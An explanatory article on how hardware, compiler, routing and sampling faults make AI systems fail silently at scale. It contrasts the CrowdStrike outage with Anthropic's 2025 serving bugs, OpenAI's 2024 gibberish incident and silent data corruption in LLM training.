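# Sudden large-scale failure of AI systems from technical faults, and why warning is weak

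## What sudden large-scale AI failure is and how it differs from a software outage

When the server behind a banking app crashes, customers see an error message, the bank's monitoring marks the machine as down, and engineers start looking for the cause within minutes. Suppose instead that a hospital group uses a language model to summarise discharge notes, and a change in the software running the model makes it swap some of the drug doses. The summaries still arrive on time and read fluently, and every server passes its health check. The error may go unnoticed until a pharmacist who happens to know the patient spots a wrong dose.

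A sudden large-scale AI failure occurs when one technical fault makes a system go wrong in thousands or millions of places at about the same time. This can happen because many users, vehicles and companies depend on the same model, software or remote service. Some of these failures are obvious, as when whole groups of robotaxis have stopped in the road together. Others are harder to notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of the answers from its Claude models while the service stayed up. Engineers developed most of the vocabulary for describing such failures long before chatbots existed.

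### Faults, failures and who notices them

The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of more than twenty years of committee work. A *failure* is the moment when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A *fault* is the cause, such as a programming mistake, a wrong setting or a damaged memory chip. Between the fault and the failure, there is often a period when something inside the system is already wrong but no user can tell.

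A fault can also sit in a system for months or years without any effect. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant, though *latent fault* is the more common term. It takes effect only when a particular input or condition occurs, which they call an activation pattern. Until then, the system behaves exactly like one without the fault.

Failures differ, too, in whether anything announces them. People who work on AI usually speak of a *silent failure* when a system keeps running and reports no error while its output is wrong. (Anyone who goes back to the 2004 paper should beware. There "silent failure" means that the system delivers nothing whatever, and a wrong answer without a warning is an "unsignaled" content failure.)

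A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several units together because they share a part, an input or a dependency. Keeping a spare, the engineer's usual remedy, does not protect against it. If two servers each break down in one hour out of a hundred, independently of each other, both are down in one hour out of ten thousand. If a fault in their shared software causes the breakdowns, both go down together, still in one hour out of a hundred. Avižienis and colleagues make the same point about running a computation on several identical channels. This protects against random hardware failures but not against a reproducible design fault, because every channel contains the fault, so they recommend separate designs instead.

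Failures also differ in who notices them. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a study by Microsoft engineers of incidents in the company's Azure cloud, notes that cloud systems cope well when a component stops completely but badly when it keeps running but works poorly. The paper describes a system with a built-in observer that checks its health and "apps" that use it, which may be programs, other systems or people. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The app suffers, but the system's repair process never starts.

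In one of their cases, a driver bug cut some virtual machines off from the outside network. The system managing them relied on heartbeats, small regular signals meaning "still running", which reached it over a local path rather than the outside network. It therefore recorded the machines as healthy until a customer complained.

Spare parts can make things worse here. Suppose a request obliges a front-end server to query *m* other servers and wait for nearly all of them, and each query passes through one of *n* core network switches at random. The chance that the request touches one particular switch is

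1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

With four switches, a request that makes a single query has a 25% chance of crossing a given switch, and a request that makes twenty queries has a 99.7% chance. A switch that fails completely does little harm because the network routes around it, but one that silently drops some of its packets stays in use and slows almost every request. Each added switch is another that could fail this way.

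Huang and colleagues also describe a typical course of events. The system first suppresses minor faults, then degrades in ways that users see but the observer does not, and finally goes down, which everyone can see. Their example is a memory leak, in which a program slowly uses up the machine's memory. The rise in memory use is a *precursor*, a measurable change that comes before a failure early enough for somebody to act on it. Memory use climbs for hours before the crash, so an operator who plots it has time to restart the program. A precursor is useful only if the failure builds up and the observer is measuring the quantity in which it builds up.

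### How a language model produces its answers

Why a language model in particular can go wrong without a crash depends on how it runs. Training leaves behind a large file of numbers, the *weights*, commonly billions of them. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability is

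p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens and T, the "temperature", sets how much chance enters into the choice. A *sampling* program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process begins again. A reply of a page takes several hundred such rounds.

The company that offers the model usually puts a *system prompt* before the user's text, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, permitted subjects and tools. It runs many identical copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, and a router sends each request to one of them. The *serving stack* consists of the chips, the compilers that translate the model's arithmetic into instructions for them, the router and the sampling software.

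A damaged chip spoils answers only for users whose requests land on it, whereas a mistake in the weights or in a system prompt reaches every copy that uses them. A small fault can also be hard to notice from outside, because the model keeps producing readable text. Suppose that at some step only two tokens have any real chance, the right one with a score of 5 and a wrong one with a score of 3. At temperature 1, the wrong token comes up about 12% of the time. If an arithmetic fault lowers the right token's score to 4, the wrong token comes up about 27% of the time, but the probabilities still add up to one and the sampler still returns well-formed English. In most programs, a bad number eventually reaches an operation that can't accept it and the program stops, but a language model has far fewer places where this can happen.

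### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage is a natural comparison because it was a conventional software failure of enormous reach, and nearly everything about it is known. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, whose "sensor" runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. On Windows, the sensor includes a kernel driver, a program that runs inside the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it released small configuration files with new detection rules without staging.

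CrowdStrike introduced the fault in sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new version defined a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed values into the rules supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for nearly five months because every rule of that type that the company shipped had a wildcard in the 21st field. The wildcard accepted any value, so the sensor never looked up the missing one. The automated tests, a fixed set of 12 cases, used the same wildcard.

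Then, at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them did check field 21 for something specific. The program that checks rule files before release passed it because that program also used the definition with 21 fields. On each machine that received the file, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. The sensor also contains machine-learning models, but they were not involved; the faulty file held behavioural rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from those models.

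CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after sending it out, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines, and attributed the broad disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by many organizations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Someone had to start them in safe mode and delete the file, GeekWire reported. Administrators who could not automate this step had to go from machine to machine, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

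Even here, there was little warning. The mismatch was a latent fault, the specific entry in field 21 was its activation pattern, and the earlier rules had all performed as expected. No machine showed a slow decline that a monitor could have detected. The case was tractable because of everything that came after the first crash.

### Five points of comparison

The clearest difference between a sudden AI failure and a software outage is how visible they are. A blue screen is obvious. When a model has a fault in its arithmetic, a cloud operator's usual instruments (heartbeats, error counts, response times) can all stay normal, because they measure only whether answers arrive. This is often a gray failure, which the app notices but the observer monitoring the system does not. In the Azure cases, users at least knew that something was wrong because their programs could not reach the network, whereas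 the reader of a fluent, false summary may not know. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, there is no failure when neither the app nor the observer sees a problem, so the most troublesome failures of a language model fall outside even the category engineers created for failures that are hard to see.

The underlying issue is whether correct behaviour has an *exact specification*. CrowdStrike's repair included an automatic check that compares the number of fields when the sensor is built. The company wrote it on the day of the failure and had it in production eight days later. Nobody can write the corresponding check for "this is an accurate and sensible summary". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) places the lack of an agreed definition of failure first among the obstacles to applying reliability methods to AI. It proposes a strict definition under which a correct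 answer that rests on invalid reasoning still counts as a failure, though a user who only wanted the answer might well disagree. Avižienis and colleagues had already allowed that failures can be "subjective and disputable", but such cases were an awkward exception for the systems they had in mind and are common with generated text.

AI failures and software outages also differ in *repeatability*, though only in degree. In the 2004 vocabulary, a fault is "solid" if the same conditions reliably trigger it and "elusive" if they do not. CrowdStrike's fault was very solid, since the crash followed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs. A language model can give two different answers to the same question even when nothing is wrong. Lowering the temperature removes most of this randomness but not always all of it, since rounding in the arithmetic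 can depend on which other requests a chip is handling at the same moment. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrong answers to a question from 1% to 2%. An engineer who asks the question fifty times on the faulty system has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no wrong answers (0.98 to the power 50 is 0.36), so one failed attempt to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence that the system is working properly. Most of the faults that survive in large, complex software are also elusive, according to Avižienis and colleagues, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

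A crash also leaves evidence of where the fault occurred. The memory dump that CrowdStrike published shows the driver file and the instruction that made the bad read. A wrong sentence from an AI system doesn't show whether the error came from the weights, the system prompt, a retrieved document, the sampler or a chip. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware and power supply up to the coordination of several agents, and trace how a memory error at the bottom can alter a model's weights and cause systematic misclassification several layers higher. Sometimes the fault may have no single location. In a hypothetical example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it,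 yet no component appears to have failed on its own. Conventional clouds have a milder form of this problem. When storage or network trouble crashed virtual machines in Azure, the detector could wrongly attribute the failure to the computing side, and Huang and colleagues report that teams blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence.

*Recovery* is easier for AI in one respect and harder in others. CrowdStrike quickly returned to a known good version, the state before 04:09, but the damage was on 8.5 million machines in other people's buildings. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restore the previous weights or prompt without touching customers' computers. However, it has to know which change to undo, which again means locating the fault. A rollback also doesn't correct the answers already given. Unlike a crashed computer, a model that was wrong for three weeks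 has left three weeks of output in patient files, program code and letters to customers. The restored version may also be less safe than it was. Pan and colleagues argue that test evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, so if the prompt, tools or document collection have changed in the meantime, the old model needs to repeat at least some of its tests.

### Where the contrast breaks down

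These five points do not strictly separate AI from other software. A model depends on login pages, load balancers and networks like any other online service, and when one of those fails, the result is an ordinary outage. Lin and Zhang accordingly count interface downtime, slow responses and insufficient computing resources among the failure modes of AI systems, along with hallucination. Conventional software can also fail silently. It can corrupt stored data or accumulate rounding errors without alerting anyone, and Avižienis and colleagues list both among the slow deteriorations they call software aging. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula fails silently too. A failure is hard to notice when nobody can easily tell wrong output from right, which is much more often the case with a learned model than with a payroll system.

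A run of American outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 shows how easily people confuse a large-scale AI failure with a software outage. People could not read their email, board their flights or move their money, and many suspected AI. The table lists the causes that the organisations or officials gave, as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

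| Organisation | Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November (11 November in some accounts) | Outlook, Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 services | A months-old latent defect, with high traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Aircraft communications and radar feeds; a nationwide ground stop of over four hours | Trouble with a router in Arkansas; heavy network traffic on old equipment |
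| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Payments, which arrived late | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technology problem, not further explained |
| Apple | 17 November | App Store, Apple Music, AppleCare | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue, not further explained |
| National Security Agency | 17 November | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

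The Microsoft case is the most instructive because it also took down an AI product. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a Windows defect that existed only in the configuration its email gateways used. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Even combined, these conditions were within normal limits, and the servers would have carried the load without the defect. Instead, they stopped responding, and the service shifted their traffic elsewhere. Walker describes servers overwhelmed as they tried to recover. Copilot, the company's AI assistant, was among the affected services, so its users experienced an AI outage even though no fault in the model had caused it.

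No public evidence links the seven events. The government and the five companies all say they have no evidence of a link or of a cyberattack. The number of outages isn't evidence of a link either. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But Walker also reports that Downdetector counted only three major outages in the preceding thirty days, when five would be typical, so this looks like bunching after a quieter month than usual. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, suggested that AI systems which write and change code could be contributing. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI or agents.

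The case for an indirect connection is stronger. AI tools have been finding security flaws far faster than people used to, and somebody has to install a patch for each one. Senator Mark Warner, in eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), spoke of pressure to patch such flaws "immediately, often all at once", on systems not built for that pace. In October, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites all over the world. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems patched after the alert about those flaws did "not come back up", and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

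Deutscher reports that Clayton also offered large-scale patching as the explanation for the other outages, but the evidence for this is weaker. It is not obvious that a security patch caused the router fault in Arkansas. Microsoft's defect was introduced by a network fix that the company began deploying over the summer, but according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the company has not specified what the fix was for. The NSA outage is therefore the only one of the seven that an official has specifically tied to patching flaws found with AI, and even in that case people were hurrying to install repairs and no model had given a wrong answer.

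## Hardware, compiler and serving faults that corrupt answers without an error message

In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave wrong answers while their servers ran normally, and the company needed about a month to find out why. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and aims for equally good answers on all three. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, three separate bugs made answers worse at the same time.

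### Three bugs at once

The earliest bug was in the router. From 5 August, it mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests, though Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that accidentally sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

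About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate can affect this many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The requests were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky": once a server had answered a message, the follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others got none. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

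On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. This caused the servers to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back.

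A day after that setting was deployed, new sampling code triggered a latent fault in the compiler for Google's TPUs. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back for that model on 4 September. Users' complaints about Opus 3 looked compatible with the same bug, so on 12 September the company rolled the code back for that model too. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but also reverted the code for it.

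### How the most likely token disappeared

The sampling bug began with rounding. Computers store a fractional number in two parts, an exponent for its scale and a fraction for its digits. The 32-bit format, fp32, has 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Google's 16-bit format, bf16, keeps the 8-bit exponent but has only 7 bits for the fraction. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company had found range more important than precision for neural networks. The shorter fraction makes rounding coarser. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/512 apart, or about 0.002.

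Claude's software computes token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. The compiler, XLA, may therefore run some operations in fp32 to save time, and the setting that permits this is on by default. The extra precision causes problems when two operations that should agree run at different precisions.

A toy sampler, far simpler than Anthropic's, shows how a token can get lost this way. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and five tokens could come next.

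| Token | Probability | Rounded to bf16 | Chance once "Canberra" is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.3995 | 0.4004 | 66.7% |
| Canberra | 0.4010 | 0.4004 | 0% |
| Melbourne | 0.1200 | 0.1201 | 20.0% |
| the | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 8.3% |
| a | 0.0295 | 0.0295 | 4.9% |

The sampler builds its candidate list in two operations. One puts the most likely token at the head of the list. It runs in bf16, where "Sydney" and "Canberra" tie at 0.4004, and it picks "Sydney" because that token comes earlier in the vocabulary. The other operation adds every token except the most likely one. It runs in fp32, where "Canberra" leads, so it leaves out "Canberra". As a result, the list includes "Sydney" twice and is missing "Canberra". When the software deletes the duplicate and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, "Sydney" has a two-in-three chance of being chosen. Every number in the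 process is a valid probability, so nothing raises an error.

Anthropic first noticed a fault of this kind in December 2024. At temperature zero the sampler should always pick the most likely token, but on TPUs that token was occasionally missing. Engineers added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to mixed-precision arithmetic, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The new code went live on 26 August.

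The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an *approximate top-k* operation, which finds the *k* most likely tokens but may make mistakes among the least likely ones, where they hardly matter. With certain batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip handles together) and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. This is worse than the rounding problem in the toy example, where only a token with nearly the same probability can replace the most likely one. If a token with a 95% probability is dropped, every other token becomes twenty times as likely, so a wrong token that should appear once in a hundred times appears once in five.

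The wildcard in CrowdStrike's rule files, like the December workaround, kept a latent fault from doing harm until somebody changed it for good reasons. But Anthropic's bug was much harder to pin down than CrowdStrike's. Its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and even with whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic has since moved to an exact top-k operation, which turned out to be much faster than it used to be, and runs some additional operations in fp32, which is slightly less efficient.

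### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bugs

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand, and the change goes first to a small "canary" group of users. None of these checks caught the three bugs. The company says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A stray token halfway through a calculation may not change the final answer, so a benchmark that checks only final answers would still mark the response correct. The evaluations were also noisy, so the effect of a fault in a small share of requests could look like ordinary variation. A small canary group would have seen few bad answers. Tests that send questions straight to a correctly configured server also can't detect a routing error, because they bypass the router.

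Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with what looked like a standard load-balancing change. The reports were contradictory because three bugs had caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers.

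Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), suggests how slowly the company worked out the extent of the faults. On 9 September it announced that it had resolved two issues, the routing error and the sampling bug, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the sampling bug. The routing error had run for thirty days before its first fix, and the corrected router did not reach Google's cloud until 16 September.

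Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and building better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks of single pieces of code. The criticism is fair for the top-k bug, because a test can check exactly whether the top-k result includes the largest number, and the same code gave the right answer on ordinary processors. But to catch the bug, a unit test would have had to use one of the affected batch sizes and model configurations, and perhaps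 the right neighbouring operations as well.

In the same article, Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wonders whether running on three kinds of hardware is worth the trouble. The variety made the diagnosis harder, but it also had some benefit, because the two TPU bugs did not affect customers on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

### The ChatGPT failure of February 2024

A similar fault at OpenAI eighteen months earlier was noticed within hours. Gizmodo reported that users began posting screenshots of ChatGPT producing gibberish on the evening of 20 February 2024, American time. One answer, reproduced in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know Why* (2024), included the words "Would it glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth". OpenAI's incident log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), shows that the company began investigating at 23:40 UTC, had identified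 the issue seven minutes later and had the service back to normal by 07:14.

OpenAI reported a fault similar to those in Anthropic's postmortem. An optimisation had introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on a GPU, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations, and the servers kept running while producing wrong text.

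The faults differed in how easily a reader could notice them. A reader can see that "grape-turn-tooth" is not a verb without knowing the right answer, whereas somebody who gets slightly worse code from Claude may blame the prompt or try again. Frequency must also matter, because a Thai greeting in an English reply is just as conspicuous, yet that bug lasted for eight days. Anthropic says that only a small subset of users might have seen such characters, while ChatGPT's nonsense was common enough to fill social media in an evening. OpenAI has not published the share of affected answers.

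The two factors multiply. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day. If 5% are gibberish and nine readers in ten recognise it, 45,000 people a day know that something is wrong. If 0.8% are subtly worse and one reader in twenty notices, only 400 people a day know, and they are mixed in with everyone who is unhappy with a normal answer. The comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because its log starts with the investigation and does not give the time of the first bad answer. The seven minutes therefore measure how long the company took to identify the issue once it was looking, not the *detection delay*, which is the time from the start of a failure until the people running the system recognise it.

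### Silent errors in other serving software

Bugs of this kind are common in the software that runs language models. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 70 resolved silent errors from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs. The most frequent symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks. Numerical precision alone caused 19.4% of the errors, with no mistake in the program's logic. The rest were spread fairly evenly across the serving program, the description of the model and the low-level kernels.

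In one of these cases, a fault in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30% without any warning. Given an arithmetic problem about a sandwich order, the faulty version correctly calculated $15 for the sandwiches, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 for the food and gave a total of $100. The same model run in a reference program answered $29. Developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding that vLLM was misusing a mechanism that limits how far back the model looks in the text.

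*Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five such programs. Over 35% of the bugs did not cause a crash. That figure includes bugs that made a program hang, which users do notice, so the share of silent bugs must be lower.

The sandwich example also suggests a way to find such faults. No one can write down an exact specification of a good answer, but there is often a slower, simpler program that runs the same model correctly, and the intermediate numbers of the two programs should match at every stage. Gu and colleagues built a tool that uses AI agents to line up the corresponding parts and compare them. Some difference is normal, because both programs round. The tool therefore runs the reference program twice, once in low precision and once in full precision, and computes

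R = ‖X_T − Y‖ / (‖X_R − Y‖ + ε).

Here X_T is the output of a component in the suspect program, X_R is the output of the same component in the reference program at low precision, Y is the reference output at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If R stays near 1, the suspect program's error is about what rounding would produce. The tool looks for the earliest component after which R stays high. On a set of real bugs, it identified the right component on the first attempt 80% of the time, at a cost of about $30 a case. It also diagnosed four new errors, which developers then confirmed.

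However, somebody must suspect a fault before using the tool to diagnose it. The tool also covers only the model's own code and kernels, so it would have missed Anthropic's routing error, in which each server was correctly running the configuration it had.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

Correct software can still give wrong answers if the chip running it miscalculates. Engineers call it *silent data corruption* when hardware returns a wrong result and reports no error. A manufacturing flaw or wear may leave one signal inside a chip slightly too slow or stuck at a fixed value. Often the flaw has an effect only with particular instructions and numbers, or at a certain temperature and voltage. The chip then stores the wrong result like any other. Memory has error-correcting codes, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao,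 2026) points out that these cannot detect an error that occurs during the computation itself.

The problem became widely known in 2021 through two papers from Facebook and Google, both quoted at length in the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021). Facebook's engineers were trying to find out why files were vanishing from a database. A program computed each file's size before decompressing it, and on one machine the size sometimes came out as zero, so the program skipped the file. The machine's logs showed no errors. The engineers eventually traced the fault to a single core, number 59. It correctly computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 52 as 142, but for 1.1 to the power 53 it always returned 0 instead of 156. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) lists a less conspicuous error from the same machine, which returned 32,809 for 1.1 to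 the power 107 instead of 26,854.

A data-analysis system at Google began to give wrong answers after a harmless change to a low-level library. The new code was correct, but it made heavier use of some rarely used instructions, and on a few machines those instructions did not work. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) calls processor cores with such defects "mercurial" and reports finding a few per several thousand machines. One mercurial core made a consistent mistake in encryption. Any other core decrypted its output as gibberish, but the same core recovered the original text, so a self-test on that core would have passed every time.

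*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's machines that about 1,000 chips per million can silently corrupt data. Among AI accelerators already known to be defective, the median chip gave 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking during training, or about one every 45 days.

This hardly matters for a single computer, but a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 defective ones at that rate, and together they would produce a wrong output roughly every three days. The estimate is crude, since some defective chips err far more often than the median and operators remove those they find, but it is of the same order as what companies have reported. Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two, according to its first report on its Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023).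 *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, including six cases of silent corruption.

### What corruption does to a model in training

In training, unlike in serving, one bad chip can affect the whole model. Thousands of chips each process part of the data and compute a *gradient*, the direction in which the weights should change. They then combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so a wrong number from one chip can corrupt every copy of the weights.

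Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested this on real defective hardware, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. They had confirmed that healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results, so they could attribute any difference to the defect.

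The error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the true gradient's size. During training from scratch, healthy and defective machines had practically the same *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token and is what engineers watch most closely. But the weights of the models trained on them drifted steadily apart. On one machine, the drift began only after about 450 steps.

Drift doesn't always make a model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues trained a finished model further on question-answering tasks, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. The predictions differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. But on one task, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the models recovered because there was enough training left. On the third machine, the spike came near the end,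 and the resulting model got 0% of the test questions right, which would be hard to miss. The same model trained on a healthy machine got 91%.

Simulated faults also leave most training runs unharmed but badly damage a few. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) completed 7,664 training runs of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, simulating a permanent defect in one of sixteen GPUs. They took the error patterns from a detailed simulation of NVIDIA's H100 chip. Depending on the number format and model, 57–76% of the runs produced a model as good as one from fault-free hardware. With the 16-bit format fp16 and a fault active at every step, the median model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 28.58, against a normal 28.54. But one run in twenty ended at 192 or worse, without necessarily crashing.

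In some runs, the loss curve stayed normal while the weights drifted, and those models later did measurably worse on reading tests. This result goes beyond what Ma and colleagues found and is more worrying, because a company watching the loss would have no reason to stop training. It is uncertain how far this applies to models thousands of times larger, trained on far more chips. Averaging over many chips dilutes a bad gradient, but Tyagi and colleagues point out that errors earlier in the calculation spread before any averaging.

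Two other experiments help explain why most corruption has so little effect. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits during the matrix multiplications of a small model in training. Only flips in the exponent, not the fraction or sign, measurably changed the final loss. This fits the bf16 format, in which flipping the last fraction bit changes a number by less than 1%, while flipping a high exponent bit can multiply it by 65,536 or more. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated physical defects in a GPU's logic gates and found that these defects flip exponent bits less often than fraction bits. Of the corrupted values, 50.68% became zero and 48.31% became wrong but ordinary-looking numbers.

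Only 1.01% of the corrupted values turned into infinity or "not a number", the marker a computer uses for an undefined result. The most common safeguard in training software checks only for these two, so it would miss about 99% of the corrupted values when they first appear. In practice it catches somewhat more, because a wrong value can grow into an infinity later in the calculation.

### Finding the defective chip

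Meta's most recent figures suggest that a few bad machines can cause a lot of work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical problems or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. All 37 came from seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had abruptly jumped by more than ten million. In Llama 3's training, silent corruption caused six interruptions, 1.4% of the total. Meta's newer category also includes other numerical errors, so the higher share does not show that chips are getting worse.

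Doing a calculation twice can reveal errors, but according to Tung and colleagues, running everything in duplicate doubles the computation, and correcting errors by majority vote triples it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that, to avoid this, Google immediately reruns only the training steps with odd measurements and compares checksums from each chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one training step in 6,700. The method takes little extra computation and points to the faulty chip, but it misses corruption that leaves every measurement looking normal. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the loss often looked normal despite the corruption.

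Testing the chips beforehand misses many defects. Mitra and colleagues report that a few days of tests after installation at Google found only 12% of the defective machines on one platform. Later tests and suspicious events such as crashes revealed most of the others. When Google sent selected chips back to their makers, the makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, studied 23 defective GPUs from their own training cluster and report in *SDCs in the Wild* that the industry's standard test programs miss over 60% of defective devices. Many of the faults appeared only with age, and they depended heavily on the data being processed, so a chip could pass a general stress test and still fail on real work.

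Tests that resemble the real work do better. Meta now runs training steps on its AMD GPUs before adding them to a cluster, and compares results across all the GPUs in a machine to find any that differ from the rest. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that this catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's tool. Google has built a self-test into the matrix unit of its Ironwood chip, and runs it at the factory and again in the data centre before the chip goes into use.

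None of these checks rules out later faults, because a healthy chip can degrade during a training run that lasts for months. Closer monitoring may also hide a fault. One of Ma and colleagues' machines miscalculated at every training step when they compared results once per step, but only rarely when they compared them after every part of the model. The extra checks had lowered the load on the chips, and the defect seldom appeared under a lighter load.

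## Updates and bad data that change every copy of a system at once

A faulty system prompt, default setting or shared data file affects every copy of the system, unlike a defective chip, which affects only the copies running on it. An edit to a prompt, setting or file reaches all users as fast as the company can send it out, often within minutes.

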